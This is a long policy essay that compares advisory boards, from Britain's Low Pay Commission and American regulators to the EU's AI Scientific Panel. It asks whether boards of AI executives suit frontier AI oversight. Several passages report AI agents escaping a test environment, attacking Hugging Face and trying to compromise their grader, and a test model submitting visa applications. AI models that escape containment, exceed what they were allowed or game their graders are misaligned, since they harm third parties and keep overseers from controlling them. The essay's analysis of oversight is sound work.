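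Three of the six signatories have a founder or chief executive on the science council: Brin of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia. The council's report is supposed to cover model control and accountability, which make up much of the accord. Those three members will therefore advise the government on whether their own companies' promises are enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have no executive on the council, but they deal with the task force directly. A seat would give them one more way to reach officials who already invite them to meetings.

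The accord fits the policy of self-regulation that Trump stressed at the September gathering. It may lead companies to adopt safeguards sooner than a law could. It also lets the administration respond to calls for rules by pointing to a promise. In 1892, Richard Olney expected the railways to get the same reassurance from a weak regulator.

### The government's own testers

A government that relies on company advice needs a way to check it. For AI models, this is mainly the job of a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. Under the June 2026 executive order behind the government's pre-release tests, companies take part voluntarily.

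Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The officials requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement leaves few documents, so outsiders will find it hard to establish how far it goes.

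Critics fear that officials could alter or play down test results to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. The centre was never independent of the executive, since it belonged to a department whose secretary the President can dismiss. With the change, the President's staff would see its results sooner and might gain a say in which ones the public sees.

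The centre was struggling before the new arrangement. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April left within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one large developer apparently saw some value in a stronger testing body.

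These problems make the council's report harder to judge. If Brin or Zuckerberg tells the task force that a risk is under control, officials could compare the claim with the centre's test results, provided the centre has tested the right models and officials receive the results intact. Other members of the council could do the same if a co-chair requested the results for them. The public could do so only if the centre started publishing again.

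## Ways to give advice force without a veto

The President faces no penalty if he never answers the science council's report on AI risk. Other governments and other American laws give advisers more force while still leaving the decision to officials. Some laws stop an official from acting until an expert body has reported. Others require officials to respond to advice, as when the minister in the chemical example had to publish her reasons for rejecting her board's advice.

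### The Low Pay Commission

British unions and employers both once opposed a national minimum wage. In 1992 the Labour Party proposed setting one at half of male median earnings, which did not help it with voters. By 1997, according to the Institute for Government's *Putting low pay out of commission*, Labour was promising to take advice from an independent commission that would include employers and employees.

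The Low Pay Commission has nine members, appointed by the business secretary. The first nine were three people from business, three trade unionists, two academics and an independent chair. In June 1998 they unanimously recommended an adult rate of £3.60 an hour, according to Eurofound's *The National Minimum Wage* (1998).

Under the National Minimum Wage Act 1998, the commission consults organisations of employers and workers, then sends the government its recommended rates, with reasons. The minister can adopt them, change them or do nothing, but must give both Houses of Parliament reasons for any departure from them. For the first minimum wage, the act also let the minister go ahead alone if the commission missed its deadline. An employer who blocked agreement in the hope of a lower figure therefore risked having no say in it.

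Governments are free to depart from the advice but have rarely done so. There seems to be no official tally, but at least four departures are on record.

| Year | What the commission advised | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | £3.20 for workers aged 18 to 20, and the adult rate from 21 | Set £3.00 for workers aged 18 to 21 |
| 2008 | The adult rate from 21 | Kept it at 22, having refused before |
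| 2013 | A freeze in the apprentice rate at £2.65 | Raised it to £2.68 |
| 2015 | £2.80 for apprentices | Set £3.30 |

All four concerned young workers or apprentices, and in the last two the government was more generous than its advisers. *National Minimum Wage* (2014), the evidence the UK government sent the commission that October, said that the government "almost always" accepted the recommendations. The government's *Low Pay Commission Triennial Review* recommended keeping the commission as a statutory advisory body.

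A high acceptance rate is no stronger evidence here than it was for the drug committees, because ministers write the commission's remit and can influence the advice before the commission gives it. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, announced a higher "National Living Wage" and a target for it without waiting for a recommendation. The commission has accepted this division of labour, writing in July 2026 that whether to have a target, and at what level, was a political decision (Low Pay Commission, 2026).

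The latest round shows how hard it is to separate the remit from the advice. Labour had promised to abolish the lower rate for workers aged 18 to 20. Arab News' *UK’s Healey says minimum wage to rise by 3.9 percent* reports that in March 2026, amid worry about youth unemployment, the government changed the remit to let the commission give more weight to the job market when setting that rate. On 23 October the commission advised a pause in closing the gap with the adult rate and a rise of 3.9% for every age group, and the government accepted all of this five days later. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases* (2026), the commission had found little evidence that earlier rises had cost young people jobs, but thought weak hiring made further large rises riskier. Its members may have reached that view under any remit, but the change made it easier for them to act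 on that view.

The equal split of seats still matters a lot, because neither side can outvote the other without the independents. *20 years of the National Minimum Wage* (2019), the Low Pay Commission's history of its first two decades, calls this the social partnership model. It also helps that the members are arguing about a number, because people who want £13.00 and £13.50 can agree on a figure in between.

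### Reactor licences and the Fermi letter

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards owes its legal position to a report that officials did not want to publish. In 1956 a power company wanted to build an experimental reactor, later called Fermi 1, near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked its safety advisers about the plan. They said there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The commission withheld their report and issued the construction permit anyway.

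The United Auto Workers and two other unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Congress had already written the committee into law in 1957, required it to review every application to build or run a power reactor, and made its reports public. Fermi 1 had a partial fuel meltdown in 1966, but a loose piece of metal blocking the coolant caused it, so the accident does not show that the advisers had foreseen the fault.

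The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, today's regulator, appoints up to 15 part-time members to the committee for four-year terms. The committee has no veto, and the statute doesn't oblige the regulator to answer its reports, although the regulator's staff normally do so in writing. Its advice has force because a licence application needs its review, so the company has to satisfy the committee's specialists or explain in public why it could not.

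Much of the committee's influence therefore comes before it writes its report. In 2020, for example, its members worried that the cooling water in a small reactor designed by NuScale could lose some of the boron that helps control the nuclear reaction. NuScale altered the design, and the regulator approved it that year. A count of how often the regulator overruled the committee would not include this kind of success.

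An administration can weaken the committee without changing the statute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required, and to focus its reviews on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". The order also set deadlines for licensing decisions. The committee still has to review applications, but with fewer people it will probably find fewer problems.

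### The clean air committee

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to respond to outside advice when it sets limits on common pollutants such as soot and ozone. The EPA must review these limits every five years, and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee recommends any changes. The committee's seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. If the EPA's proposal differs from the committee's advice in an important way, the EPA must explain why in the published proposal.

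This duty is stronger than most because a court can review the explanation. In 2006 the committee advised lowering the annual limit on fine soot from 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 13 or 14, but the EPA kept it at 15. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained how 15 protected public health. The agency lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

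The duty does not force the agency to agree. In 2008 the EPA set a weaker ozone limit than the committee wanted, and the same court upheld the health-based limit. The judges found the agency's reasons sufficient, partly because the committee had not made clear how much of its recommendation rested on science and how much on a policy judgement about acceptable risk. An advisory body that wants courts to take its advice seriously should separate its scientific findings from its policy judgements in its reports.

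The EPA can avoid having to explain a disagreement by appointing a committee that agrees with it. In October 2017 Trump's first EPA administrator, Scott Pruitt, introduced the ban on advisers with agency grants that the Union of Concerned Scientists later challenged in court. A year later his successor, Andrew Wheeler, named five new members to the clean air committee and disbanded a larger panel of soot specialists that had been helping it. In 2019 most of the committee saw no sufficient reason to lower the soot limit. The disbanded specialists met on their own and recommended a limit between 8 and 10, but in 2020 the agency left it at 12.

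President Biden's EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021. Most of the new members also recommended 8 to 10, and the agency chose 9 in 2024. Some new studies had appeared since 2019, but they can hardly explain the whole change. Both administrations could say they had followed their scientific advisers.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the members again and said it would look for replacements. That November the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the limit of 9, arguing that the previous administration had cut corners in adopting it. The EPA has to explain its disagreements with the committee when it proposes a rule. By asking judges to remove the limit, it could seek the same result without first explaining why it disagreed with the committee that had recommended the limit.

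### Ninety days to answer a crash investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft, rail and other transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. Its five members are full-time officials, not outside advisers, and the President appoints them with the Senate's consent. But the board cannot make rules, so it depends on others to act on its advice.

When the board sends a recommendation to the Transportation Department, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give detailed reasons for a refusal and a timetable for an acceptance, and the public can read both. The secretary faces no penalty for a late or evasive reply, but the board tracks each recommendation and publishes whether it considers the response acceptable.

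By the board's own figures, recipients have acted favourably on roughly four in five of its recommendations, but a recipient can reply promptly and still take decades to act. In 1970 the board called for automatic controls to stop trains that were about to collide. Congress did not require them on main lines until 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020.

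Officials act on advice faster after a vivid accident. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. That March, the board urged aviation officials to close a helicopter route near the airport when certain runways were in use, and they restricted it within days.

The board also has a useful way of dealing with companies that know more than it does. An aircraft maker such as Boeing, an airline and the pilots' union can join an investigation as "parties" and help establish the facts, because the investigators need their engineers and records. Parties can submit proposed conclusions, but they do not take part in the board's analysis or vote on the cause.

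### Europe's forum and panel for AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly separates people with a stake from people who judge. Companies can sit on its Advisory Forum, but its Scientific Panel admits only experts who are independent of AI developers. The European Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026.

The forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, and five permanent members, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity. It gives opinions when the European Commission or the AI Board, a body of national governments, asks for them, but nobody has to respond to them. The law calls for a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. *Recital 150*, in the act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), says the forum should include the "social partners", meaning employers' and workers' organisations. American law does less for labour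 on the AI committees.

Campaigners dispute the balance of the AI Act Advisory Forum's membership. ECNL, a group that defends civil society organisations, counted 36 members from registered non-profits, or about a fifth, in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*. That probably understates the non-commercial side, since academics sit on the forum too. Campaigners have a stronger complaint about timing. In EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 35 organisations and researchers objected that officials had discussed changes to the AI Act mostly with industry before the forum existed.

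At their second meeting, on 16 November, the members at least divided the leadership, electing one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Scientific Panel has 60 members, the most its rules allow. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. While serving, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family, and officials publish the declarations. The European Commission may dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not provide for dismissing them because of their advice. They are therefore better protected than most American advisers are, although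 officials still decide whose term to renew.

The ban on contracts is open to interpretation. Outside testers often need an agreement with a developer to examine its models, so a strict reading would exclude some of the people who know most about them. Former employees can join, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, is a member. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chairs the panel. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is also a member, and most of the others are academics.

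National governments insisted that the panel include at least one expert from each member state where a suitable candidate applied. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone who understood the most advanced models. He wanted more people with direct experience of testing such models. The final list includes several, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who both run AI safety research organisations.

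### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the European Union or is capable enough to fall under the act's stricter rules. The procedure has four steps.

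1. Members draft the alert. They can do so on their own initiative, without a request from the AI Office.
2. More than half the members, which at present means 31, vote to send it. The alert must name a contact at the company and set out the facts and reasons.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.
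4. The AI Office either closes the alert or acts. It can demand information, evaluate the model or require the company to reduce the risk, and serious cases can end in fines or the model's removal from the market.

Two weeks is very fast, but the duty is weaker than it looks because the regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. Oddly, the Office must give reasons for refusing a lesser request, in which a third of the members support asking a company for documents. The European Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would draft an unwelcome alert without pay.

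No qualified alert seems to have become public by the end of November 2026, but the panel has had influence in other ways. On 9 October it held a special meeting about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the European Union, and what the companies had since changed.

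The lack of an alert so far is weak evidence about the panel's independence. The AI Office gained enforcement powers only on 2 August and sent its first formal requests on 29 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Members had less need to issue an alert when officials were already asking questions. A better test will come when the panel is worried about a model and the AI Office would rather not act.

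### The board that could decide

The National War Labor Board could decide the disputes brought to it, a power that all these bodies lack. After Pearl Harbor, union leaders and employers agreed to avoid strikes and lockouts for the rest of the war, so they needed someone to settle their disputes. President Roosevelt created the board in January 1942 with four members each from industry, labour and the public. If government conciliators could not settle a dispute that threatened war production, the labour secretary sent it to the board, which decided by majority vote.

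The public members could side with a different group on each issue. In a July 1942 case involving several steel companies, the board capped general wage rises at 15% above January 1941 levels, which the unions resented. It also required union members to stay in their union until their contract ran out, which many employers hated. That rule was a more solid gain for labour than the statement of principles Hillman had won on the 1940 advisory commission, because employers had to follow it.

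Most did, though not all. Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, refused to keep the membership rule in its contract, and in April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. Unions also defied the board. Coal miners struck repeatedly in 1943 for more than the wage formula allowed, and Roosevelt seized the mines.

The board could not send soldiers or fine anyone. When a group of trucking employers challenged one of its orders in 1944, a federal appeals court held that the order was in effect advice to the President, which no court could enforce or review. Its orders were binding in practice because everyone expected Roosevelt to back them. A peacetime government would find it much harder to seize a company that ignored its board.

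### Who has to answer

The bodies differ most in what their advice obliges someone else to do.

| Body | Who must answer | How fast | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Pay Commission | The minister, to Parliament, if departing from the advice | No fixed number of days | Members of Parliament can press for reasons, and a court might find the decision unlawful |
| Reactor safeguards committee | Nobody by statute, though the regulator's staff normally reply | No statutory deadline | The report is still public |
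| Clean air committee | The EPA, if its proposal departs from the advice | When it publishes the proposal | A court can send the rule back |
| National Transportation Safety Board | The transportation secretary | 90 days | No penalty, but the board can publicise the failure |
| EU Scientific Panel | The AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | The regulation sets no penalty |
| National War Labor Board | The employer or union in the dispute | By the date in the order | The President could seize the business |

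A short deadline is not enough to make officials act on advice. The slowest procedure here, the five-yearly review of air pollution limits, led to a lower soot limit after a court rejected the agency's reasons. The AI Office's two-week deadline is useful in an emergency, but an official who wants to do nothing can meet it by closing the file without taking action.

Who receives the answer matters more. The EPA has to satisfy judges who can overturn its decision, and a British minister has to face members of Parliament who may have low-paid constituents. The AI Office mostly gives its answer to the panel whose advice it is rejecting. If it had to publish its reasons for closing an alert, with trade secrets removed, the European Parliament and outside researchers could check them against what the model later did.

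## Whether boards of executives suit frontier AI

Unlike Europe's Scientific Panel, President Trump's science council cannot issue warnings that officials must deal with. The case for filling it with executives therefore rests on what they know about frontier AI and what they can get their companies to do.

### What the defenders claim

The White House science office said the council contains "the Nation's foremost luminaries in science and technology" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). The argument from expertise is stronger for AI than for most industries, because a handful of companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models. But it also counts against the council Trump chose, because only two of the 13 members he named in March 2026, Sergey Brin of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, come from companies that compete to build the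 most capable models. Trump left out Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk.

Another argument for advisory boards is speed, but they have not been especially quick. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a September 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote, "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time." He wanted companies to set standards together in the meantime. The Homeland Security board took about seven months to produce a voluntary framework, and the science council seems to have published no report on AI risk more than eight months after Trump named its members. By contrast, the task force and six AI companies agreed on dates for auditors and internal controls at a single meeting in December, without an advisory board.

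Executives can also commit their companies, which a professor cannot do. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, though neither needed a council seat to do so. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the companies have let evaluators in but without the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also quotes Amodei's own view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

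The best argument for limiting executives to advice is that it keeps elected officials responsible for the decision. Voters can punish a president who gets AI wrong but cannot remove the head of Nvidia. Rock-Torcivia cautions that the council's recommendations could give the President political cover for what he already wants to do. That would make him less accountable, because he could say he was following expert advice.

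### Incidents that companies disclosed late

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and they also tried to compromise the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed further breakouts. CNA reports that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered it.

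An AI breakout may leave its clearest traces in the developer's own logs, which could make it easier to hide from a minister than an explosion at a chemical plant. An executive could answer every question at an advisory meeting truthfully without mentioning the incident, and officials can treat that silence as a bad sign only if they know there is something to disclose.

Late disclosure does not prove concealment. A company may need weeks to work out what its agents did, and it may not have known about an incident that outsiders found. But this does not support the argument from expertise, because executives cannot advise on a breakout they do not know about.

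*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the White House task force told AI companies it would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a vice chair, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). A working system would probably improve the council's advice more than a few extra members would, because the council would know which incidents to ask about.

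Outside evaluators could also check what executives say, but they may have conflicts too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. This looks like the more serious conflict, since Accenture's position resembles that of a drug adviser paid only by the sponsor.

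The council may not want such evidence. Its co-chair, David Sacks, has dismissed outside assessments of AI as "pseudoscience", according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026).

### The argument over slowing down

Amodei's September essay called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models until safety research caught up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was not among the supporters. Zuckerberg did not endorse the idea in his response, arguing, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product.

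That incentive exists, but it mainly protects customers. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI's test agents when they attacked it.

The science council includes Zuckerberg and Huang but none of the three company heads outside Google who supported slowing down. Sacks has gone further than either member, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* explains that he resigned as Trump's AI adviser in March but stayed on as the council's co-chair. If the council reports that no slowdown is needed, readers will not know whether that conclusion came from the evidence or the choice of members. The Homeland Security board included Altman, Amodei and Huang, so it could at least have heard both sides.

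Even with both sides present, the President would have trouble interpreting their advice. A chemical company benefits from less frequent inspections, but it is much harder to tell whether slowing down would cost Anthropic and OpenAI money or protect their lead over newer companies. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that companies sometimes seek regulation to hold back competition, but may also be acting out of caution before they go public. The cheap-talk model assumes that the listener knows which way the adviser leans, but the President may not know which way these companies lean on slowing down.

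Any agreement to slow down would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Officials would again depend on the companies for evidence.

### When competitors help write the safety rules

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He worries that established companies could use safety rules to keep competitors out. One way they could do this, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, is by helping to set the safety threshold for a type of model, which gives them influence over whether and when a competitor's model can pass it.

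Officials can reject a threshold that an advisory board recommends, but they may not be able to tell a necessary test from one that only suits a member's methods. Applying a rule only to very capable models would spare most start-ups but still burden a company about to catch up with the leading developers.

Weak rules can favour established companies too, especially those with poor safeguards. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Even if the testing did benefit Anthropic, it could still make models safer.

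Meetings between competitors also carry a legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn competitors who simply agree to produce less, without considering the agreement's purpose, but they weigh benefits against harms when a restriction belongs to a legitimate joint project. Holland & Knight therefore distinguishes a promise to slow development collectively from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The joint research would be much easier to defend.

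In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim may fail, but it gives lawyers a reason to stop executives from discussing release dates with one another.

Lawyers disagree about whether safety could justify such an agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that the law allows this trade-off, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that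 defence.

Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed a special exemption for AI companies but saw value in official guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that his company, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without an exemption, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

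Companies run much less antitrust risk by sharing facts about threats than by agreeing on how fast to develop AI. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as how to recognise and block them. Mondaq suggests that the same approach could cover weaknesses in AI models and incident reports. It would not clearly cover discussions of release timing or spending on training.

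Competitors can also agree to do too little about safety. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined car makers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean up emissions beyond what the law required. AI executives on an advisory board could similarly agree on a minimum safeguard and then do no more than it requires.

An official board offers some protection against these risks. American courts generally let competitors petition the government together, so executives can jointly advise the President to slow development by law. They have much less protection if they agree among themselves to slow down. A government lawyer at meetings and detailed minutes would make it easier to show which they had done.

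### A president who need not listen

In September Trump dismissed the companies' safety warnings as a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, which supports outside auditors. Executives may have helped change his mind. Eastland reports that Amodei, who has no council seat, dined privately with Trump two days before the signing. Elections were also five weeks away, and a poll had found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who wanted stricter limits on AI.

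Executives can still influence a president in private, even if the president is free to ignore a council's advice. This is a modest argument for having a council, since formal meetings normally produce minutes, unlike private dinners.

The corresponding danger is that the public mistakes a council for oversight. The Homeland Security body had "Safety and Security" in its name but could not inspect models. Trump said the accord "really is a form of protection", although it has no legal force. Defenders of the science council can reply that it has never claimed to regulate anyone. That is fair as long as officials do not cite the council when asked why there is no law.

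### What a union member would add

According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, a list that does not include unions.

A labour member would be most useful on jobs. Anthropic, for example, has proposed wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take lower-paid work. A union official could explain how quickly displaced workers need the money, and whether people found jobs after earlier retraining schemes. The official might also know how employers use AI in practice, including things an executive who sells the software may never hear about, such as whether workers get into trouble for overruling it.

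A union official who represents warehouse workers would probably have little to add on model safety, because she cannot tell whether a model behaves better when it detects a test. The union leader on the hypothetical chemical board understands the reactors because his members run them, but few people who train frontier models belong to a union.

Safety researchers who work for AI companies, or have recently left them, would be more like the reactor operators. They could tell officials which tests a company had skipped. But current employees risk their jobs by speaking freely, and former ones may still own shares or be bound by confidentiality agreements.

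### Eight questions about four boards

The earlier checklist makes it possible to compare the two AI bodies with the wartime commissions.

| Question | 1916 commission | 1940 commission | Homeland Security board | 2026 science council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The President, from cabinet nominees | The President | The homeland security secretary | The President |
| Who can dismiss them? | The President | The President | The secretary | The President |
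| How many have a business stake? | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 13 of 22 | 12 or 13 of 13 |
| Do members have opposed interests? | On labour standards, but hardly on output | On labour standards and prices | On who answers for an AI system's faults | On chip and power prices, but hardly on slowing down |
| Which conflict rules apply? | None in the founding law, some from 1917 | None in the founding law | Unclear | Unclear |
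| Does it have staff and evidence? | Specialist committees, many of them suppliers | Its own staff, many from industry | No power to inspect models | Energy Department staff, and agency data through the co-chairs |
| What did it publish? | A wartime declaration on labour | Labour principles at the time, minutes in 1946 | One framework | No AI-risk report by early December |
| Is there a duty to respond? | No | No | No | The President must tell Congress within a year of a public report |

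Some of these entries are open to dispute. The 1940 commission looks the least commercial of the four, but industry's share would be larger if it were measured by hours worked instead of seats. Counting only business interests also makes the labour and farm members look more independent than they were, because they had interests of their own.

Counting only AI, software, chip and cloud companies would reduce the Homeland Security figure to ten. The science council's total depends on whether John Martinis counts as an academic or a businessman.

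The conflict rules for the science council are unclear because its members' legal status is unclear. The Homeland Security framework may have been too broad for the main conflict-of-interest law to apply, whatever the members' status.

The "hardly on slowing down" entry for the science council is based on members' financial interests, but their views may not follow those interests. Hassabis supported slowing down although he works for Google, so Brin and Zuckerberg might disagree about it. There is no public record of the council discussing the question.

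It is also hard to judge a body's influence from the table. The wartime commissions had weak conflict rules and no right to an answer, yet they shaped billions of dollars of purchases because the armed forces needed their members' help. The science council is the only one of the four with any right to an answer, but it has not obviously changed a decision on AI risk.

### Three tasks for an AI board

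The design suits some tasks much better than others. An industry board is a reasonable place to share technical facts, provided that companies send engineers who know the answers. If one company discovers that AI agents can escape through a shared software tool, its rivals and the government benefit from hearing about it quickly. Members can check many such claims themselves, and the antitrust risk is fairly low.

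However, a board cannot be the main way to report incidents, because it depends on members to volunteer bad news about their own companies. Incident reports need deadlines and a government office that receives them every day. They may also need legal protection. CNA notes that the law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026.

Chief executives are most useful in planning for emergencies. Suppose AI agents break into a power company's computers. The developer may have to shut down a popular model, a cloud company may have to cut off the machines it runs on, and the power company may have to go back to manual control. Their executives can agree in advance who will do what, and commit staff and money to the plan. They all want to stop the attack, although each would prefer that someone else bear the cost.

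The Homeland Security board was better suited to this than the science council because it included companies that ran critical infrastructure. A union representative would help too, since the workers she represents would know whether a night shift had enough people to run a power station by hand. The board should write and rehearse the plan before an attack, because officials could not wait for 13 chief executives to arrange a meeting during one.

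A board of executives is poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe to release. If OpenAI's chief executive sat on the board, he would have a direct interest in approving OpenAI's model. If he withdrew, his competitors would be advising on a product that threatened their sales. They might be harsh to delay it, or lenient because their own models would be reviewed next. To judge it properly, they would also need to see confidential test results and discuss its release date, and that kind of exchange between competitors raises antitrust concerns.

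A self-regulatory organisation, in which companies write and enforce rules for themselves, would not remove the conflict. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let AI companies set one up for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, included self-regulation among his priorities for the task force. Such a body could perhaps update standards faster than Congress could. But if executives controlled its decisions on releases, they would have the same interests as on an advisory board and more power to act on them.

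The people who judge whether to release a model should be able to examine it, and their income should not depend on the answer. The developer should still supply the evidence and explain it, as an aircraft maker helps crash investigators without voting on the cause. Executives from other companies could suggest tests that the evaluators have missed, but they should not see the confidential results or vote on the release.
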